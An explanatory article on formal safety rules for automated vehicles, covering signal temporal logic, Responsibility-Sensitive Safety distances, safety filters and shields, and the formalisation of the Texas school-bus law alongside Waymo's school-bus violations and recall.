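| Step | Gap | Gap − 12 | Braking | Braking − 4 | Best braking margin, this step or next | Larger of gap and braking margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | −2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
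| 3 | 13 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0 | −4 | | |

The minimum of the last column is +1, so the run satisfies the rule. If the driver brakes one step later (0, 0, 3, 5, 0) and the gaps stay the same, the last column becomes 2, −1, 1, 1 and its minimum is −1. At step 1 the gap is a metre too short, and braking reaches only 3 by the next step.

A run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative, while a result of zero is inconclusive. Fainekos and Pappas also proved that every run close enough to a satisfying one satisfies the formula too. For the first run, if every gap reading is wrong by less than 1 m and every braking reading by less than 1 m/s², the real drive still obeyed the rule. This is useful for a car that estimates distances with a camera, provided somebody can bound the camera's error, which is hard in fog.

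The same margin can also account for changes between readings. Suppose a sensor measures the gap every 0.1 seconds and the gap never changes faster than 20 metres per second. No moment is more than 0.05 seconds from a reading, so the gap can differ from the nearest reading by at most 1 metre. If every reading is more than 1 metre above the required minimum, the gap stayed above that minimum between readings too.

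The minimum in the worked example compares metres with metres per second squared, so its size depends on an arbitrary choice of units, although its sign does not. If someone records the gap in kilometres, the first run's result falls from 1 to 0.001, even though the car did the same thing. Engineers therefore normalise the quantities, for instance by dividing each margin by its threshold. The two results then become +0.083 and −0.083, both set by the gap margin, which is one-twelfth of the 12 m threshold. This still involves a judgement that missing 12 m by 1 m is less serious than missing 4 m/s² by 1 m/s².

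The min and max rules can also understate the margin. Every run satisfies the formula "gap ≥ 12 or gap < 12", so no disturbance could cause a violation, yet at a gap of 12.5 m the rules give only 0.5. This error is on the safe side, because the computed number never exceeds the true margin. Fainekos and Pappas call that number an estimate and reserve "robustness degree" for the exact distance to the nearest violation.

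Another weakness is that the minimum depends only on the worst moment. A car that is a metre too close for one step gets the same −1 as a car that is a metre too close for an hour. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) offers a measure based on averages instead, and *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) measures slack in time. The worked example shows why timing needs a separate measure, since the first run had a margin of +1 but a one-step delay was enough to break the rule.

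### Monitoring, searching and controlling

Engineers can use the same formula in three ways. The first is monitoring, in which a monitor evaluates the formula on a single run, either from a recording or while the product operates, and reports any violation. Monitoring needs no model of the car, but it doesn't show whether other runs would satisfy the formula. It can also report a violation too late. In the second run above, the car breaks the rule at step 1, but the monitor can't detect this until step 2, when braking has reached only 3 m/s² and the gap has shrunk to 10 m.

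The second use is to find violations in simulation before anyone drives the car. An optimiser varies what the surroundings do, such as when the lead car brakes, and looks for a run with a negative robustness degree. The robustness degree guides the search, because a run that scores 1 is nearer to a violation than one that scores 5.

In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) instead used STL to describe the causes of failure. They simulated a car turning left across the path of an oncoming car, which could unexpectedly brake, accelerate, change its turn signal or change whether it turned. A genetic algorithm searched for STL formulas for the oncoming car's behaviour that led to the most probable collisions. Simulations that followed the best formulas produced at least ten times as many collisions as a standard sampling method. The formulas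 also give engineers a readable pattern instead of a long list of numbers.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. Yu and colleagues address this for systems whose physical behaviour engineers can describe with equations, such as a heart cell with a pacemaker. They turn the negated formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of modes, and run it alongside the model. A standard tool then checks whether any run within the time limit can violate the constraint, up to a chosen robustness threshold. They also checked their main proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The method needs equations for the system, and nobody has comparable ones for how a street scene becomes a camera image.

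The third use is to constrain a controller. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to plan the next few seconds, carries out the first command and then plans again. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) shows what the rule "x stays above 3 for the next 2.1 seconds" means for the planned values:

min{x₀ − 3, x₁ − 3, …, x_K − 3} > 0

A controller that accepts only plans meeting this condition treats the rule as a hard constraint. Merely adding the robustness degree to a reward would not make the rule a hard constraint. The guarantee still depends on the model's predictions and holds only while some plan satisfies the formula.

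### What plain STL leaves out

STL formulas refer to a fixed list of signals, but the objects in a camera's view appear, overlap and vanish. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a requirement that plain STL cannot state directly: the software must assign every new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. Uber's software broke this rule in Tempe. A detection network also breaks it on a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, by labelling the same person a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the next.

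Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic adds phrases such as "for every object in this frame" and "there is an object". It can refer to an object's class, the network's confidence in that class, and the area its bounding box covers. For example, an engineer can require that a car's box overlap its position in the previous frame, which rules out cars that seem to jump from one place to another. Some of these checks work without correct labels, and they exposed labelling errors in public datasets. The extra expressiveness makes monitoring slower, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a part of the language that can be checked efficiently on recordings. *PerceMon* (2021) monitors related formulas while the system runs.

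The logic relies on a tracking program to give each object one identifier and keep it. If the tracker instead issues a new identifier whenever an object's label changes, no identifier ever changes class, so the rule is satisfied even when the failure it was meant to catch occurs.

Some conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the object", have no obvious signal. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define such predicates by example. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes, and the predicate holds if the current embedding is close enough to that of a reference image. In one example, the robot must not grasp an object, so the embedding must stay within a distance of 0.409 from those of images of the empty gripper. Over four frames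 the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427, and the monitor reports a violation in the last frame, where the gripper has closed on the object. The researchers set thresholds from calibration images, using a method whose statistical guarantee holds only if later images come from the same distribution. The margin in the last frame, 0.409 − 0.427 = −0.018, has no physical unit, so it can't be converted into centimetres.

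Each run of a system either satisfies or violates a plain STL formula, so plain STL cannot express a limit across runs, such as the requirement that fewer than one in a million end in a collision. Probabilistic versions of STL can require a predicate to hold with at least a stated probability, which suits uncertain sensor readings but is weaker than a hard constraint.

Plain STL also cannot compare separate runs, so it cannot express "If two drives differ only slightly in what the camera records, the car brakes almost equally hard in both." An extension called HyperSTL can, because it adds variables that stand for whole runs. A simpler extension is enough to compare values within a single run. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL*)* (2024) covers one that stores a value for later use, so that a rule can require the speed to fall to half of what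 it was when the alarm sounded.

### Finding contradictory requirements

A product may have dozens of requirements, written by different people, and no design can meet two that contradict each other. Satisfiability checking asks whether any signal at all could satisfy the whole set. Melani and colleagues give a pair of railway requirements about an angle *a*:

- G[3,50] F[5,20] (a ≥ 80): at every step from 3 to 50, the angle reaches 80 at some point 5 to 20 steps later.
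- G[10,60] (a ≥ 80 → G[20,40] (a < 60)): if the angle reaches 80 at any step from 10 to 60, it stays below 60 from 20 to 40 steps later.

The two requirements cannot both be met, though each looks reasonable on its own. Applied at step 5, the first requires the angle to reach 80 at some step *s* between 10 and 25. The second then requires it to stay below 60 from *s* + 20 to *s* + 40. But the first, applied at step *s* + 15, requires the angle to reach 80 again between *s* + 20 and *s* + 35.

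Melani and colleagues' program finds such conflicts by building a tree called a tableau. The root contains all the requirements at time 0. An "always" requirement adds its condition to the current time step and carries over to the next. An "eventually" requirement splits the tree into a branch that meets the condition now and a branch that postpones it. The program abandons a branch when its numerical conditions conflict or a deadline passes. If a branch has no requirements left to meet, the requirements are consistent and the branch provides an example signal. If every branch fails, the requirements contradict each other.

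For G[0,10] (x > 5) and F[0,11] (x < 0), the program finds at time 0 that *x* cannot be both above 5 and below 0, so it postpones the second condition. Nothing changes until time 10, so it jumps there, and it succeeds at time 11. These jumps save a lot of work when time windows are long. On 37 requirements for a satellite's orientation control, the program took 1.9 seconds, while an established method had not finished after two minutes. On the railway set, the program was slower than that method.

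Three of the requirement sets tested were contradictory: the railway set, the satellite set and one for a car's transmission and fuel control. Melani and colleagues had adapted all three from published examples, so the contradictions may not have existed in real products. A set of 31 requirements from an aerospace company was consistent. The method works only with discrete time steps and bounded time windows, and its memory use grows exponentially in the worst case.

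The same program can test whether one requirement follows from others by checking whether the others can hold while that one fails. This would help engineers confirm that detailed requirements still imply the safety goal above them. A consistent set of requirements may still be impossible for a real car to meet, because the program accepts any signal that fits the formulas, including one where the gap jumps from 2 m to 100 m in a single step. Engineers have to add the car's physics to the requirements to exclude such signals.

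## From "do not collide" to a rule a controller can obey

The requirement "never collide" gives a controller too little warning. Suppose a controller rejects any command that would cause a collision within the next 0.1 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time, so the controller rejects nothing until the gap is down to 2 metres. Even if the car then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the vehicle at about 19 metres per second.

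The controller therefore has to keep the car inside a control invariant set. Written out, a set C of safe states is control invariant if

for every x in C, some command u gives f(x, u, w) ∈ C for every permitted w

The function f describes the physics, and w is whatever the surroundings do in that step, such as how hard the lead car brakes. If the controller always picks such a command, the state never leaves C, so the controller can ensure future safety by checking only the present state.

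The size of C depends on what "permitted" covers. If other drivers may do anything physically possible, no state on a busy motorway belongs to C, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from steering into it. Someone therefore has to decide which of other drivers' behaviours the car must be ready for.

### The safe following distance

The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS starts with two cars in a single lane, neither of which ever reverses. The rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. Four parameters describe the worst case: the rear car's response time ρ, the maximum acceleration *a* it might apply during that time, the minimum braking *b* it will apply afterwards, and the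 hardest braking *B* expected from the front car.

1. During the response time, the rear car may still be accelerating. It covers at most v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of at most v_r + aρ.
2. It then brakes at *b* or harder and needs at most (v_r + aρ)² / 2b to stop.
3. The front car brakes at *B* at most, so it travels at least v_f² / 2B before it stops.
4. The rear car has to stop behind the front car. The gap must therefore be at least the distances in steps 1 and 2 minus the distance in step 3:

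d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B)

The first row of the table gives the result for two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². Each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Travelled during response (m) | Own braking distance (m) | Front car's braking distance (m) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
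| None | 10.4 | 57.8 | 25 | 43 |
| Response time of 1 s | 21.5 | 66.1 | 25 | 63 |
| Own braking of 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 10.4 | 115.6 | 25 | 101 |
| Front car stops instantly | 10.4 | 57.8 | 0 | 68 |

At this speed 43 metres is just over two seconds of driving, close to the two-second rule that many drivers learn.

The cars could also touch while both are still moving, which comparing their stopping points would miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude this by assuming that *b* is smaller than *B*. If the two cars reach the same speed while both are braking, the front car slows faster from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both.

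When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*, and then it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The derivation shows that no collision happens during the response. Afterwards the car is either at a safe distance or stationary, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment, and by induction the car never hits the one in front during the whole drive.

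The gap can shrink below 43 metres during a proper response, so that figure is not itself the edge of a control invariant set. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, use a condition that holds throughout:

gap ≥ v_r² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

At 20 metres per second, the rear car needs a gap of 25 metres to stop behind the front one if both brake now. The RSS distance is 43 metres because it adds 18 metres for a half-second delay. A car closer than 25 metres may still avoid a collision if it can brake harder than the assumed 4 m/s². For this reason, *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, replaces the RSS distances with ones based on physical limits. The RSS distances are deliberately cautious, which suits a car on the road but not a search for situations that are only just survivable.

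### Blame and the other rules

RSS does not require a car to avoid every collision, which would be impossible on a motorway. It requires the car never to cause one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as a mathematical reading of the "duty of care", the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They start from five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
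- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The rule for cutting in uses a safe sideways distance, derived the same way as the following distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too small, and the required response depends on which became too small last. A car that drifts towards one alongside it must stop drifting, while a car that closes in from behind must brake. Under the right-of-way rule, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, provided there is room to stop.

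When there are many cars nearby, the controller calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. The limits never conflict, because RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, a car could be required to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at once.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules, a result they call "utopia". So if two cars in full view of each other collide, at least one broke a rule. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this is commercially appealing because a manufacturer whose car followed the rules can argue that it was not responsible for the crash.

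Hidden objects make blame less clear. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers on motorways often leave less. RSS therefore lets a driver assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the driver behind may crash without breaking a rule, while the car that swerved avoids the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible in such a case.

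Their treatment of pedestrians shows the difference between "never cause a collision" and "never collide". A car with a green light may pass a crossing at normal speed and assume that a person waiting at the red light will stay on the pavement. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, it hits her but still satisfies the specification. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake. The braking rule would have applied in Tempe if Uber's software had recognised the woman as a person crossing the car's path when the sensors first detected her. The car was then about 110 metres away and, with the values in the table's first row, would have needed 68 metres to stop.

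### Turning parameters into declared assumptions

A car cannot measure how hard the car ahead can brake, so somebody has to choose *B*. A low value allows short gaps, but the proof fails whenever the driver ahead brakes harder than that. An infinite value assumes that every moving car can stop instantly, which requires a 68-metre gap in the example and, according to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, does not allow a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set the values. Even the choice between plausible values matters. Hasuo's example uses a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², which reduces the 43-metre gap to 34 metres.

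The engineering association IEEE has since published IEEE 2846, a standard for assumptions of this kind. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in any safety model for automated driving. It is not tied to RSS, and it includes methods for checking whether a model accounts for the minimum set. IEEE also lists 2024 guidance on applying the assumptions and a 2025 amendment.

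The standard requires developers to write down their environment assumptions, so a reviewer can dispute the figure of 8 m/s² without reading any code. The figure can still be wrong, because a front car that hits a fallen boulder will slow much faster than any standard allows for.

### Ice, hills and bends

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what the RSS formula leaves out. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found that its braking figures depend on conditions a car can hardly determine. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of the three.

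Friction between tyres and road limits braking. Some tyres grip so well that a car can brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), so nobody can prove an upper limit for the front car without restricting which tyres people may fit. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and the greatest possible deceleration is

g (μ cos θ − sin θ)

where μ is the friction coefficient and θ the angle of the slope. With μ = 0.1, a plausible value for ice, the result is negative on a slope of 6 degrees. The car cannot slow down at all, and no following distance is long enough. Bends also reduce braking, because the tyres have to supply the force that turns the car. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total and the bend takes 6, only 5.3 remain for the brakes.

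Conditions can also change during the manoeuvre. The front car may brake on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice, so the slippery-road row in the table keeps the front car's braking at 8 m/s². Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed by a car on ice behind one on a good surface, both travelling at 25 m/s, and got more than half a kilometre, which would be unacceptable on a dry summer day.

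Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car can manage only 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula returns a required gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point. But the rear car closes in by about 2.4 metres before it has slowed to the front car's speed, so if the gap is smaller than that, the two collide while moving. This is consistent with the original proof, which assumes that the rear car's braking is weaker than the front car's, but a developer who puts in the real braking figures could easily overlook that condition. They add a second calculation to cover this case.

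To handle changing conditions, they propose dividing the operational design domain into many small pieces, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover icy hills. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within each piece, and the car switches between pieces as conditions change. It can also switch early, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow.

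This allows short gaps on dry roads without assuming that every road is dry. The guarantee depends on the car choosing the right piece, and whether it does is a matter of probability. The constraint is therefore hard within each piece, but the claim about the whole drive is probabilistic. Koopman and colleagues want to keep uncertainty out of the proofs, and they acknowledge that the method does not remove it.

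### Machine-checked proofs and manoeuvres with a goal

Strauss and Mitsch later made the proof of the car-following rule more reliable by carrying it out in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their model allows any acceleration within the car's limits while the gap is safe and requires the proper response otherwise. The theorem therefore covers every controller that stays within these bounds, whether it is hand-written or a trained neural network. They also proved the rule for cars driving towards each other and translated simple controllers into Python while preserving the proof.

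A proof about a model does not cover a front car that brakes harder than the model allows. Strauss and Mitsch therefore derive monitors from the same model. At each step, a monitor checks whether the model could have produced the observed movement. If it could not, the proof no longer applies. Monitors help engineers find errors in simulation and learn which assumptions fail in practice. On the road, a monitor may detect the unexpected braking too late to keep the guarantee.

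Another shortcoming of RSS is that a car can follow its rules and avoid collisions without reaching its destination. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, describes a car that must cross two lanes and stop at a marked point on the hard shoulder. In one simulation, the car cut in dangerously under its original driving software. With the RSS rules imposed, it drove safely but never reached the shoulder, because it reacted to each nearby vehicle without planning ahead.

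*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) extends RSS to prove that the car will reach its goal as well as avoid collisions. Each statement in its logic has four parts: a starting condition, a manoeuvre, a goal, and a safety condition that must hold throughout. The engineer begins with the last manoeuvre, stopping on the shoulder, and works out the states from which it succeeds. Those states become the goal of the manoeuvre before it, the lane change, and so on back to the start. In Hasuo's simulation, the car with the extended rules braked, merged behind the other vehicle and reached the shoulder. In a second simulation, it accelerated, merged in front and arrived sooner than the same car with the original rules.

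Producing these rules is laborious because engineers have to derive and prove one for each driving scenario separately, as *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) notes. Nobody has a complete list of the scenarios a car will meet.

### "Provably safe", modulo assumptions

Users of the forum LessWrong argued at length over whether such results justify the phrase "provably safe". The post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* used RSS to defend the Guaranteed Safe AI approach. It proposed combining formally verified basic software, sensors with known failure rates, and the RSS rules. The neural network would still drive, but simple verified code would restrict its commands to what the rules allow. The original text said that if all cars obeyed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

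A commenter named Oliver called this an obvious falsehood. He argued that the road may be more slippery than the car estimates, that the software may misread the road layout even when every sensor works, and that real pedestrians do not follow the RSS rules. He also wrote that RSS did not mention pedestrians, but later accepted that the 2017 paper covers them, in his view very briefly. The author replied that the claim concerned accidents the car *causes*, changed "have" to "cause", and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for events such as lightning strikes.

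Oliver objected because he cared about outcomes, not responsibility. He argued that a car could comply with RSS and still drive recklessly near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. The author answered with a rule from the paper: on a residential road, a car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from where a pedestrian is standing. That figure comes from assuming that the pedestrian speeds up at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate. As the author said, the rule is definite and a car can obey it. But a child who keeps accelerating at that rate for one second covers a metre, which supports Oliver's point.

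Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued that to be cautious at the right moments, the car has to recognise when it is seeing something unlike its training data, and he believed that no method can guarantee this. The car would also have to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles. He concluded, "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He suggested speaking of provable safety "modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author agreed with the general statement but did not agree that it defeated the narrower claim about causing accidents, and put "modulo assumptions" in the title.

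Another commenter doubted that verified code could usefully restrict a neural network, arguing that either it would forbid so much that the car drove badly, or nobody could prove that the permitted actions were safe. The author replied that most RSS rules amount to limiting speed and keeping distances, which a program can check easily. This is convincing for following another car, where the rule is a single inequality, but less so for the pull-over manoeuvre, which needed a new logic and a proof covering several sequences of manoeuvres.

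The critics were right about the original sentence, and the author conceded that by changing it. The narrower claim is that a car obeying RSS does not cause accidents if the assumptions hold. This is correct almost by definition, since RSS also defines what counts as causing an accident. How much safety this provides depends on how many real crashes involve a broken assumption, and measuring that requires crash data.

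### Enforcing a rule around a learned controller

A manufacturer that accepts a rule still has to make a neural network obey it. Engineers usually leave the network unverified and put a small, checkable program between it and the brakes.

A safety filter based on a control barrier function lets the network drive freely when there is plenty of room and restricts it gradually as danger approaches. The barrier function *h* assigns a number to each state and is zero or more exactly on the set that the car must not leave. The filter accepts a command *u* only if

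ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes under that command and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary *h* is zero, so it may not fall at all. If the network's command fails the test, the filter substitutes the closest command that passes.

For the following car, the condition from Strauss and Mitsch's proof supplies a barrier function, if one ignores the response time:

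h = gap − v_r² / 2b + v_f² / 2B

Assume that the front car brakes as hard as it can. The terms containing its speed then cancel in ḣ, and the inequality becomes a limit on the rear car's acceleration:

acceleration ≤ b (αh / v_r − 1)

With both cars at 20 metres per second, *b* = 4, *B* = 8 and α = 1 per second, the filter allows an acceleration of 3 m/s² at a gap of 60 metres and none at 45. It requires braking at 2 m/s² at 35 metres and at the full 4 m/s² at 25. The network may command any acceleration below these limits.

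A shield applies the same idea to a system with a finite number of states. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe the standard construction as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment chooses the worst result. For example, suppose a car is on a road divided into cells, with a wall at the end, and can change its speed by one cell per step. At speed 2 with no free cell ahead, the car hits the wall whatever it does, so the algorithm marks that state as lost. At speed 3 with two free cells, the car's best choice is to slow to 2, but this uses up both cells and leads to the lost state, so the algorithm marks this state too. It repeats the process until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the control invariant set, and the shield blocks an action only if it could lead out of that set.

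Cano and colleagues extend shields to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. A shield can compute these from the car's recent positions, but it has to remember one position for speed, two for acceleration and three for jerk. On a road with 100 cells, three remembered positions make a million combinations. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can work with less memory. They reduce the work by discarding the combinations that break the speed limit before they consider acceleration.

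The simplest arrangement, a simplex architecture, switches to a different controller rather than correcting individual commands. Hasuo describes a version using RSS in which the learned controller drives while a decision module monitors the RSS condition. When the module predicts a violation, it hands control to a plain program that carries out the proper response. Engineers have to verify only the decision module and the plain program. The drawback is that the switch replaces everything the network was doing, including any evasive steering that might have worked better than braking.

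*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies barrier functions beyond cars, in a design for laboratories where AI systems run the experiments. It concentrates formal verification on these functions, the decision logic of a "safety kernel" and the emergency shutdown, because formal verification works best on small components with clear interfaces.

### What enforcement takes for granted

All three methods need the true state of the system, or an estimate with a known maximum error. The filter above uses the gap and both speeds, and if a camera overestimates the gap, the filter brakes too late. The methods also require the car to start inside the control invariant set. When another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, the car is outside the set. It can still brake, but the proof no longer guarantees that braking will prevent a collision.

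The model must also be right. Suppose a decision module uses the 43-metre rule, which assumes braking of 4 m/s², on a road where the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s². The car in front makes an emergency stop on a patch of dry road. The module switches to the fallback controller exactly when the rule requires, and the controller brakes as hard as the tyres allow, but the car still hits the stopped car in front at about 15 metres per second, or 55 km/h.

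## What is lost when an informal safety rule is made precise

A safe following distance can be derived from physics, because "do not hit the car in front" concerns positions and speeds. Many other rules a car must obey are written only in ordinary language, for people who already know what a bus, a student and a hand signal are. Whoever turns such a rule into a formula has to decide questions that its text leaves open. The Texas rule on school buses is a good example because it is short and most drivers would call it clear, yet Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken it.

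### The Texas school-bus rule as a formula

Section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code* applies to a driver who approaches, "from either direction", a school bus that has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus is operating its visual signal, the driver must stop before reaching the bus. The driver may not proceed until the bus moves again, the bus driver signals to go ahead, or the visual signal stops. Drivers do not have to stop for a bus on the other roadway of a highway with separate roadways, or for a bus on a controlled-access highway that is in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross.

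Seven predicates are enough for a first version:

- *ahead*: the car is approaching a school bus.
- *loading*: the bus has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student.
- *signal*: the bus is operating its visual signal.
- *exempt*: one of the two exceptions applies.
- *released*: the bus has moved off, its driver has signalled the car to go, or the signal has stopped.
- *level*: the front of the car has reached the bus.
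- *halted*: the car is stationary.

Let *duty* stand for ahead ∧ loading ∧ signal ∧ ¬exempt. In temporal logic the rule then becomes two formulas:

G (duty → (¬level W (halted ∨ released)))

G (duty ∧ halted → (halted W released))

The first formula means that the car does not reach the bus until it has halted or been released. The second means that once the car has halted, it stays halted until it is released. W is a weaker form of "until" that also holds if the car is never released. With the ordinary "until", a car still waiting at the end of a recording would count as having broken the law.

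### The decisions behind each predicate

"Approaching" is hard to define. If an engineer defines it as "the gap to the bus is shrinking", a car that has stopped is no longer approaching, so its duty ends the moment it halts and the second formula never applies. The definition has to be closer to "the bus is ahead on the car's route". "From either direction" is also a problem, because it suggests the two directions of the bus's own road and leaves out a car coming from a side street.

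The signal has at least two readings. The statute refers to the lamps required by another section, which Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 547.701* describes as four alternately flashing red lights, visible at 500 feet in normal sunlight. The state police count either flashing red lights or a stop sign as the signal in Texas DPS's *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018). If the lights go out a second before the stop arm folds away, a car that moves off in that second complies with the rule under the first reading but not the second.

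The software also needs a time window to recognise flashing, because a single image cannot show it. Suppose it treats the signal as over when it has seen no lit lamp for one second. A shorter window would let the car leave sooner, but a passing lorry that hid the lamps for that shorter time would cause the software to treat the signal as over while the lamps were still flashing.

The statute also does not account for stopping distance. A car travelling at 35 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 38 metres to stop. If the duty begins when the car is 20 metres from the bus, the car cannot avoid violating the first formula. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of a flashing warning signal light* reduces this problem by requiring the bus driver to switch on the warning lights while the bus is still stopping. A controller can therefore begin braking before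 the bus has stopped and the duty applies. But because the bus is still moving at that point, "the bus is moving" cannot serve as the release condition. The software has to record that the bus stopped first, and someone has to decide whether rolling forward 30 centimetres counts as moving off.

The exceptions depend on the road layout, which a developer can record on a map in advance. The statute helps by defining roadways as separate only if they are divided by a space where vehicles may not drive, a physical barrier, or a clearly indicated section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane alone does not count. But a mapping mistake would be serious because it would switch off the rule for every car in the fleet at that spot.

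Dropping a clause from the rule can be cautious or dangerous. If the software ignores the bus driver's hand signals, the car waits longer than it must but still obeys the rule. Ignoring the exception for separate roadways, however, may make the car stop in fast traffic where nobody expects it.

Finally, the statute does not address what a driver can see. If a van hides the bus's lights, *signal* is still true or false, but the car cannot detect which. It could treat "unknown" as "on", treat it as "off", or ask a person. Treating it as "on" keeps the car from passing illegally, but the car would then wait indefinitely beside a parked, empty bus whose lights were hidden, and the formulas would count this as perfect compliance. Treating it as "off" avoids the long wait but lets the car drive past children.

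### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator on board came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation, reports that the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. Georgia has its own statute, but the phrase "either direction" in the Texas wording leaves side-street cases like this one unclear.

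Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the repair can be a software update. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. When some cars were then stopped or stopping for a school bus, their software wrongly calculated that they might be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. The update, which Waymo had finished installing by 17 November, prevents the software from prioritising clearing the road over staying stopped for the bus.

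*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta public schools documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined and said its fixes were sufficient.

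The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has a left-turn lane but no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It asked a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

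Waymo has not published how its software represents the school-bus rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule itself was at fault. The two formulas show that the car could have driven off wrongly even if the rule was correct. According to the video evidence, *signal* was true and *released* was false when the car drove off, so the car broke the second formula. If the software took the worker's answer as the value of *signal*, *released* became true and driving on was permitted. A monitor that used the same value would have reported no violation. Someone or something still has to judge whether a rule's predicates are true, however exact the rule is.

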